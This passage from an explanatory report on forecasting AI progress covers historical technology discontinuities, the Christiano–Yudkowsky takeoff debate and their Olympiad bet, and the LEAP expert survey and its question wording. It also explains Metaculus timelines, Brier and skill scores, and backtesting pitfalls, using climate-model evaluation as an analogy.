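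The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of them had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one worth at least a century. Often the trend before a jump was too unclear for the jump to mean much, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with the past. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both clear and worth at least a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

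The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. It also counts a jump at any point in the period they studied, which was thousands of years for some trends and only a few years for others. The average rate was about one large, clear jump per trend every thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. The rate for modern technology is probably higher, because nine of the ten events happened after 1850.

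If each trend has a 1% chance of a jump per decade, a forecaster who follows 50 independent trends for ten years has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one jump. A surprising result on one AI benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI progress in general moves in jumps.

Whether an event counts as a jump can also depend on the curve fitted to past progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship came about 400 years early compared with an exponential or straight-line trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years early compared with an accelerating curve that fits the same data better.

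Some of the jumps came from steady progress towards a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to cross it. The first aeroplane to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles had to be very fast to reach their targets, and Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Forecasters who want to improve on the average rate can look for similar thresholds in AI, such as the point where a system becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised.

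### The dispute over smooth progress

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI would transform the world over years, with very powerful systems arriving before incredibly powerful ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would have plenty of warning. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended the world, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much.

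Christiano argues that if a slightly worse AI would be nearly as valuable, competition will lead someone to build and sell it first. Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. For example, chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery behind human intelligence, but they haven't built any part of a spaceship. Similarly, in a nuclear reactor, raising the number of new fissions that each fission causes from 0.999 to 1.001 makes a dying reaction grow.

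Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems. He added that how likely this explanation was beforehand limits how far the example should change anyone's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives smooth progress a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, and thinks that even if intelligence behaves like other technologies, the gap between chimpanzees and humans had a 50% chance of arising this way. The gap can't have been more than 100% likely on the opposing view, so it can at most halve the odds, to 4.5 to 1, which leaves smooth progress with at least an 82% chance.

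The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends mostly on the 90% figure. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Christiano's essay treated smooth progress as the default without defending a reference class for it. He thought the essay implicitly relied on mature, competitive manufacturing industries and dismissed cases such as nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, the program that broke the trend in computer Go. His own examples show that small technical changes can have sudden large effects, but they can't be used to estimate a probability either, because he chose them for having such effects.

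Christiano gave a more testable version in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), claiming that large jumps are unusual where many people are already making steady progress, and that valuable problems usually attract many people. AI Impacts' data are consistent with the first claim. Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in its trends, even though the researchers had looked for trends likely to jump. But they did not sort the trends by how many people were working on them, so their data don't show how common jumps are in crowded fields.

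The two men also disagreed about what would count as evidence against smooth progress. Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero, an AI that by one estimate learned Atari games from about a quarter as much play as its predecessor. Christiano replied that few people had worked on that problem and that he might have given such a jump a 10% chance. For the jump to favor a rival view, forecasters using that view would have to assign such jumps a higher probability without doing worse on the many cases where nothing dramatic happened. Christiano said his view would be seriously challenged if a clever idea in a field with few researchers led to a major AI application.

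### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term question on which their predictions differed, because both expected plenty of ordinary progress first and both allowed for occasional surprises. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model. But a bet on the economy might not pay Yudkowsky until just before the end of the world, too late for the money to be of much use to him.

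Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would earn a gold medal by the 2025 contest at 8%. Yudkowsky's figure was at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. Under a common scoring method that uses base-2 logarithms, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if an AI earned gold by then, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

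In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's account that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the prediction market on the bet had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. Forecasters in a separate tournament had also thought a gold unlikely.

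An observer who had trusted the two men equally could now give Yudkowsky 67% of the weight and Christiano 33%. Even that shift is probably too large, because Yudkowsky had also thought a gold less likely than not, and Christiano conceded that neither had thought carefully enough about the question for others to update much. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a commenter who was evidently Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

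The bet had even less to do with whether smooth progress should be the default. As Christiano wrote beforehand, there was almost no trend in Olympiad results to extend, and few people had been working on automated proof. He did plan to raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, so he thought the result had some bearing on the question. But the claim that progress is smooth was about fields with many researchers, so a win in a field with few could not refute it.

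### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed a different default in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" includes technologies that transform society. They expect AI to take decades to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products, and the changes people make to use those products. A company can release a new model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff, work out who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its work. Factory owners took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where errors are dangerous.

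In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team that AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies, and that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. More importantly, an AI company can use its own systems to speed up its research before hospitals or factories adopt them. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to delay the events in *AI 2027*, which begin inside one company.

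The record of past technologies does help in estimating how likely AI is to be adopted by a given date. If AI remains a tool that organisations have to learn to use, the long adoption lags Comin and Hobijn found make widespread change within five years unlikely, though the shorter lags for newer technologies weaken this argument. The record is little help in estimating whether developers will build an AI that can do the adapting itself, because none of the 15 technologies could. On that question, people who call AI "normal" are only asking those who disagree to explain why it would be different.

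Members of both teams later described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning roughly a system that really can do what people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it in the near future, but that it might not arrive this decade. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, and thought systems could soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks while still failing at mundane tasks.

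This makes much of the dispute over defaults a dispute about how likely strong AGI is by a given date. Suppose both sides give rapid social change by 2035 an 80% chance if strong AGI arrives by then and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If one side gives strong AGI a 10% chance, its overall probability of rapid change is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%, or 12.5%. If the other gives it a 60% chance, the result is 50%. The two sides still differ over how soon strong AGI could arrive, but they have agreed that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

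## Asking experts and forecasters which trajectory is likeliest

Many planners ask people who follow AI closely how likely strong AGI is by a given year and combine their answers, because neither a fitted curve nor the history of technology can show that probability. The resulting baseline depends on whom they ask, how they combine the answers and how they word the question, and a change in wording alone can move it by decades.

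### Combining many answers into one

A single best guess doesn't show how sure someone is, so AI surveys often ask for several points on a probability distribution. For a quantity, they may ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A person who gives 9%, 18% and 28% thinks there is one chance in four that the result will be below 9% and one in four that it will be above 28%. For a date, they may list certain years and ask how likely the event is to happen by each, or list certain probabilities and ask for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened.

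Suppose seven forecasters give AGI a 5% chance by 2030 and three give it 60%. The median is 5%. If the three raised their answers to 99%, the median would not change, but the mean would rise from 21.5% to about 33%. Using the median protects the result from a few careless or extreme answers, but it also discards a well-informed minority. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is a compromise, and gives about 13% in the original example.

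Another drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100% when people divide 100% among several outcomes, whereas means always do. Suppose three forecasters give slow, moderate and rapid progress 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%.

Averaging forecasters' dates can produce a date that none of them expects. If one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031 and another is sure it will arrive between 2055 and 2065, the average of their central dates is about 2045. A *pooled distribution* avoids this by averaging the probabilities they give to each year. In this example, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 and no chance of arriving from 2032 through 2054, so a reader can see the two camps.

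### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, or waves. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters, selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

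The institute recruited the experts mainly from lists of highly cited researchers, leading economists, AI company staff and researchers at policy organisations. Of the 4,013 people on its expanded lists, 280 (about 7%) took part. Most of the other experts came through recommendations. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

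The participants weren't fully representative of the people invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to bring these shares closer to the invited group's and found that the main results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for differences between the people in a group who took part and those who didn't. If the lab employees who took part were unusually cautious about AI, doubling their weight would make the bias worse.

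For most quantities, the panel's headline figure is the median of the experts' medians. For example, the headline forecast is that Americans will use generative AI during 18% of their working hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The middle half of the experts' pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%.

Murphy and colleagues also split the variance of each pooled distribution into two parts:

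total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first part of the variance measures how unsure each expert is, and the second measures how much they disagree. For working hours in 2030, individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and the pooled standard deviation is 22 percentage points. If the experts agreed on the average outcome but stayed just as unsure, the standard deviation would still be about 16 points. Across all questions of this kind, the two parts are almost equal.

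Pooling forecasts is better for showing the range of opinion than for predicting accurately. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one.

Experts' forecasts differed little by profession. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between professions were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, so there may be small differences, but a baseline from the panel's economists would look much like one from its computer scientists. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

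### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

The first wave described three scenarios for what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use those abilities. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes good literature reviews, handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and seldom solves hard scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cancer cures by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

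The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, which would mean the panel thought moderate progress was the most likely trajectory, with almost an even chance.

However, the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress, not how probable each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give her a 90% chance of winning.

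The physicist titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it even if progress isn't. The share she should expect is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

This is her best answer, even though she believes 23%, because the institute scores the square of her error. If it scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%.

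The same arithmetic also works backwards. If a is the share who choose "rapid" when it happens and b is the share who choose it when it doesn't, an expected share s implies a probability of (s − b)/(a − b). An answer of 23% could therefore come from very different beliefs:

| Choose "rapid" if it happens | Choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability implied by 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
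| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Even this calculation assumes that people answered the question as written. The scenario descriptions took up most of three and a half pages, and titotal thought many respondents had given their own probabilities instead. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had done so. Nobody knows how many others did, so there is no reliable way to convert the averages into probabilities.

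The institute defended the question's form but corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what he expects his peers to conclude. The question also gives the institute something to score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast AI progressed. titotal agreed that scoring is useful but replied that one number can't separate those opinions. A person who answers 50% may trust the panel and think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panelists will choose at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored.

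Karger also objected that one question out of 18 had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest, but the question was one of only a few about AI progress as a whole, so it is the one readers would most naturally use to choose a baseline.

### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario requires a great deal of progress. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and pointed to the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The Metaculus question requires a more capable robot than the scenario does, so the comparison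 is only suggestive.

One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the closest scenario, so the slow one also covers any world with less progress. The same author said some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both reactions are understandable, because the scenario combines abilities that are advancing at different speeds. METR's 12-hour time horizon for February 2026 suggests that AI had roughly reached the software part, though METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs and don't test the scenario's household robots.

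The reply makes the question answerable but the 28% harder to use, because "slow" covers both a future in which AI hardly improves after 2025 and one in which it gains every ability in the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues described the result as a forecast that AI would plateau close to its current level, which fits the first future much better than the second. The lack of a lower option may also have made the middle one look more natural, an example of the partition dependence described earlier.

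However the experts interpreted the question, on average they favoured the middle scenario and gave substantial weight to the other two. The averages are too ambiguous to use as probabilities in a budget or a calculation of expected loss. If the institute repeated the question in the same words, a large change in the answers would be more informative than the answers themselves.

Readers who rely on a summary can also miss the forecasters' qualifications. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that supplied superforecasters for the panel, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for what the superforecasters had said about AI's progress in forecasting. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but it was right to send readers to the full report.

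### Using the scenarios as conditions

In more recent waves, respondents have instead forecast what would follow if each scenario came true. In the ninth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid.

The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered possible benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Median forecasts of economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 reached 5% in the rapid scenario, compared with about 2% a year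 over the past two decades. Forecasts of average life satisfaction hardly differed between scenarios.

To combine these conditional forecasts into one, a planner still needs a probability for each scenario. Suppose she moves 18 percentage points from the slow scenario to the rapid one, raising the chance of rapid progress from 5% to 23%. If she treats the medians as averages, the number of deaths she expects in 2050 falls by about 200,000. Two of the readings of "23%" in the table above differ by the same 18 points, so her plan would depend on which reading she used.

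### The panel's dates for AGI

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel gave dates for the arrival of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

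The survey first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. When the survey asked when this would happen if it did, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The experts' even chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional. If we treat the expert medians as one person's beliefs, with an 80% chance that the condition holds, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 50/80, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional chances for the two dates, so the overall median is about 2057, some seven years after the conditional one. The dates also refer to when the panel agrees that AGI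 exists, which could be some time after the system appears.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate are more specific. When the wave began, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median date for eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The two expert medians are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. Many experts may have expected that, but each question has its own median, so few may have held both views. A planner who builds a trajectory from a panel's medians can therefore get one that hardly any member believes in.

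The eighth wave was also the first to repeat an earlier question. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, panelists compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These averages include only people who answered both times, so new members can't explain the rise. Most participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much.

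### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest known effect of question wording on AI timeline forecasts. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

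An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents should therefore have expected the second milestone no later than the first, but their forecasts put it 69 years later. AI Impacts had also found gaps of more than 60 years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, so this wasn't a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues couldn't say what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation of labour had first considered a series of specific jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about whether such machines could exist.

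The date by which AI researchers expect automation depends heavily on whether the survey asks about tasks or occupations, so 2047 alone is the answer to only one version of the question. The direction of change is more dependable, because both dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations.

*Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an online analysis, attributes almost all of the variation in public AGI dates to people using different definitions. The LEAP results make that hard to believe, because LEAP's panelists worked from detailed definitions and disagreement between them still accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

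### A crowd's baseline can move later

Anyone can submit forecasts on Metaculus and update them at any time. One question there is when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a system must pass a long adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. In 2020, the median forecast was about 50 years away. By the start of 2025, it had moved to 2031, and on 26 July 2026 it was October 2032.

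The move from 2031 to 2032 doesn't necessarily mean that the crowd had become more pessimistic, because the passing of time could explain most of it. If "2031" means the middle of that year, the median was about six and a half years away at the start of 2025 and a little over six in July 2026. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, as long as it hasn't arrived yet, will always put the median the same distance ahead. With a median wait of six and a half years, that chance is about 10% a year, and the median date moves one year later for every year without AGI.

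Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so its median can move when different people become active, even if nobody changes their mind. Individual forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. The forum post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

Metaculus forecasts also depend on how the question defines general AI. On the same day in July 2026, the median for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests and needs no robotic skills, was August 2028, four years before the date on the other question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that forecasters who earned their reputation on near-term events may be much less accurate about a radically new technology decades away.

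## Scoring a baseline against what happened

Surveys, trend lines and reference classes all produce baselines that people can compare with later events. The test is fair only if, before anyone knows the outcome, the forecaster fixes the question, names the data source that will settle it and writes down a simple comparison forecast. Once the outcome is known, she uses the same formula to calculate her own error and the comparison forecast's error.

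Suppose a forecaster predicts the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of 2027. She has to say whose measurements count, at what success rate, and whether a model that only its developer can use is eligible. She also needs a rule for results that come out late or give only a lower limit. If she leaves these choices until 2028, she will already know which options favour her baseline.

The data source for a long-range question can also stop being useful before the question resolves. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models get nearly full marks. A five-year forecast of a benchmark score therefore needs a fallback, such as a named successor test.

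### Formulas for the error

For a quantity, the simplest score is the absolute error:

absolute error = |forecast − outcome|

If the forecast is 40 hours and the outcome is 80, the error is 40 hours. For a quantity that keeps doubling, it is often better to measure the error in doublings, |log₂(forecast / outcome)|. Forecasts of 40 and 160 hours are then both off by one doubling, although the higher one is off by twice as many hours.

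For a yes-or-no question, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

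Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.25. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The absolute error |p − o| lacks this property, because she could reduce her expected error from 0.42 to 0.30 by saying 100% instead of 70%.

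The skill score compares a method with something simpler:

skill score = 1 − (method's error / comparison forecast's error)

If a method has an average Brier score of 0.15 and the comparison forecast has 0.20, the skill score is 0.25, meaning the method's error is a quarter lower than the comparison forecast's. A perfect method scores 1, and one worse than the comparison forecast scores below zero.

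Ranges need a different check, which is to count how many contain the outcome. If a forecaster publishes ten 90% intervals for unrelated quantities, about nine should. But even if her intervals are perfectly calibrated, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer will. Ten results can therefore reveal gross overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence, and a single result is very weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good.

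### Why "no change" is too easy to beat

Suppose the time horizon is 10 hours today and has been doubling every six months. A year later, it turns out to be 80 hours.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 hours | 3 |
| Same growth rate | 40 hours | 1 |
| A forecaster's own model | 20 hours | 2 |

The forecaster's model has a skill score of 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, against "no change" and 1 − 2/1, or −1, against "same growth rate". Its forecast was more accurate than assuming no change, but less accurate than extending the trend.

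"No change" doesn't become a better test over longer periods. If a forecaster projects half the true growth rate, her error in doublings is half that of "no change", so she scores 0.5 whether she forecasts one year ahead or ten. "No change" can be hard to beat for an exchange rate, which has no dependable trend, but when a quantity has grown for years, the comparison forecast should grow too. The forecaster should name in advance the past period that sets its growth rate. METR's fitted doubling times for different periods differ by more than a factor of two, so choosing the period afterwards could turn a good score into a bad one.

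Simple comparison forecasts have a good record elsewhere. Since the early 1980s, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised contests that test forecasting methods on held-back values from many data series, most of them from business and economics. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reviews 40 years of results. In a 1979 study that preceded the contests, a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast was 1.4% more accurate on average than the Box–Jenkins models that most statisticians then favoured. A method that mainly averages recent values did better still. Statisticians disliked the result, but the first two contests gave similar ones. In the third, published in 2000, a simple method still won, beating the seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast by about 2.5%.

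Complex methods won clearly for the first time in the fourth contest, which used 100,000 series. The organisers' comparison forecast was an average of three simple methods. The best entry combined a statistical model with machine learning, and its error was 9.4% smaller than the comparison forecast's and 19.3% smaller than the seasonal "no change" forecast's. Every entry that relied on machine learning alone did worse than the comparison forecast.

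This record is a good reason to require a complicated AI forecast to beat a simple one, but it doesn't show that the simple one will win. MOFC, the centre that runs the contests, reports on its page *M1 competition* that each method's accuracy depended on how far ahead it had to forecast. The page also mentions the statistician Paul Newbold's objection that a single contest can't settle such a broad question. AI forecasters also often look years ahead, and they have only a few dozen data points, whereas the winner of the fourth contest could learn from a large number of similar series.

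### How backtests mislead

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so forecasters also backtest their methods. A backtest can produce results the same day, but it can make a method look better than it would have been in use.

Organisations revise their data, so a backtest can start from figures that forecasters didn't have at the time. METR originally put GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes, but its January 2026 table gives 214. A backtest of an August 2025 forecast that uses the newer table therefore starts almost two-thirds of a doubling higher than a forecast made that month could have. METR's update log also lists a March 2026 correction of a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Statistics offices likewise revise national income figures for years, so some economists keep the figures as first published and test their methods only on those. AI forecasters can do the same by saving a dated copy of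 the data with every forecast.

Hindsight also affects which benchmark a forecaster uses, just as it let Farmer and Lafond leave out technologies that failed to improve. In 2022, nobody knew which AI tests would saturate or turn out to be faulty. Trying many combinations of benchmark, period and curve makes the problem worse. If 20 methods have no predictive value and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a backtest by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A researcher who reports only the methods that passed will sincerely believe that they work.

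Backtests also tend to contain far fewer independent observations than forecasts. If someone makes a one-year forecast at the start of every month for three years, she has 36 forecasts, but neighbouring ones share eleven months of events. One good year for AI makes a dozen of them too low together. When n errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent errors:

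effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasts. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts, but these covered only 53 technologies, so they needed simulations to judge whether the errors were larger than chance would produce.

### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

A conditional forecast can fail because its model is wrong or because its inputs are. Climate researchers have a method for telling these apart. A climate model calculates how much the Earth warms for a given *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Modellers have to assume future forcing, which depends on what people burn and build. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some models assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020 and would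 have projected the wrong warming even with perfect physics.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), scored 17 projections published from 1970 onwards. They tested each one only on the years after its publication, because modellers sometimes adjust uncertain parameters with past temperatures in mind, so a good match to the past isn't always an independent test. They left a 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of temperatures were too noisy to judge it by.

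They compared each projection with observations in two ways. One used warming per year, which includes errors in the assumed forcing. The other used warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × warming / forcing

Suppose a climate model projects 1.0°C of warming from a forcing of 2.0 watts per square metre, but the forcing turns out to be 1.2 and the warming 0.6°C. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7, so the projection and the observations both imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling. The projection was 0.4°C too high entirely because the assumed forcing was too high.

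Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations when compared on warming per year, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little. When the comparison used warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent: five more projections became consistent and one became inconsistent.

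The best-known case is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen and his team published in 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than observed, mainly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons. Relative to forcing, the projected warming was about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), a difference small enough for Hausfather and colleagues to count the model's response as consistent with observations. The scenario's skill score rises from 0.48 to 0.79 when they judge it by warming relative to forcing instead of warming alone.

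J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill score of 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for response. Like several other early models, it made the atmosphere respond too strongly, probably because it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so anyone who scored only the temperature would have missed them.

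The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting for the inputs raised the number of consistent projections but not the average score. These scores compare each projection with a forecast of "no change", which was plausible in 1970, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades, but less so by the 1990s. A score of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that climate models are three or four times as good as the best entry in the fourth Makridakis contest, which beat a seasonal "no change" forecast by 0.19.

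The correction assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, and it worked badly for Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stopped growing after 2000. Forecasters can also use it as an excuse, because they can nearly always find an input to blame for a failed prediction. Publishing the model and its inputs in advance prevents this, because anyone can then run the same model with the true inputs. The uncorrected score still matters, since a city that built sea walls for a predicted temperature needed that prediction to be right, whatever caused the error. The IPCC has since shown the corrected and uncorrected comparisons together in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

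The same calculation would work for AI. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that capability rises by 0.53 units in a year if training compute quadruples, and by 0.42 if it only doubles. Suppose a forecaster expected compute to quadruple and predicted a gain of 0.53, but the gain was 0.42. To find the source of the error, she has to know how much compute the developers used. If it doubled, her model was fine and her compute forecast was wrong, but if it quadrupled, the model needs fixing.

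### An audit of the public record

For most leading systems, nobody outside the company can look that up. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint that collects public evidence up to 12 August 2026, gives the most detailed count of what is missing. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones and concluded that the public data couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions.

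His sample contains 62 systems. The 35 with released weights all have an estimate of training compute, but none has a time horizon from METR. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but only 8 have a compute estimate, none of them released in 2026. A forecaster who wants to relate time horizon to compute has to rely on the seven systems with both numbers, or model the missing values. The gaps also aren't random, because the companies with the strongest systems are the ones that stopped publishing.

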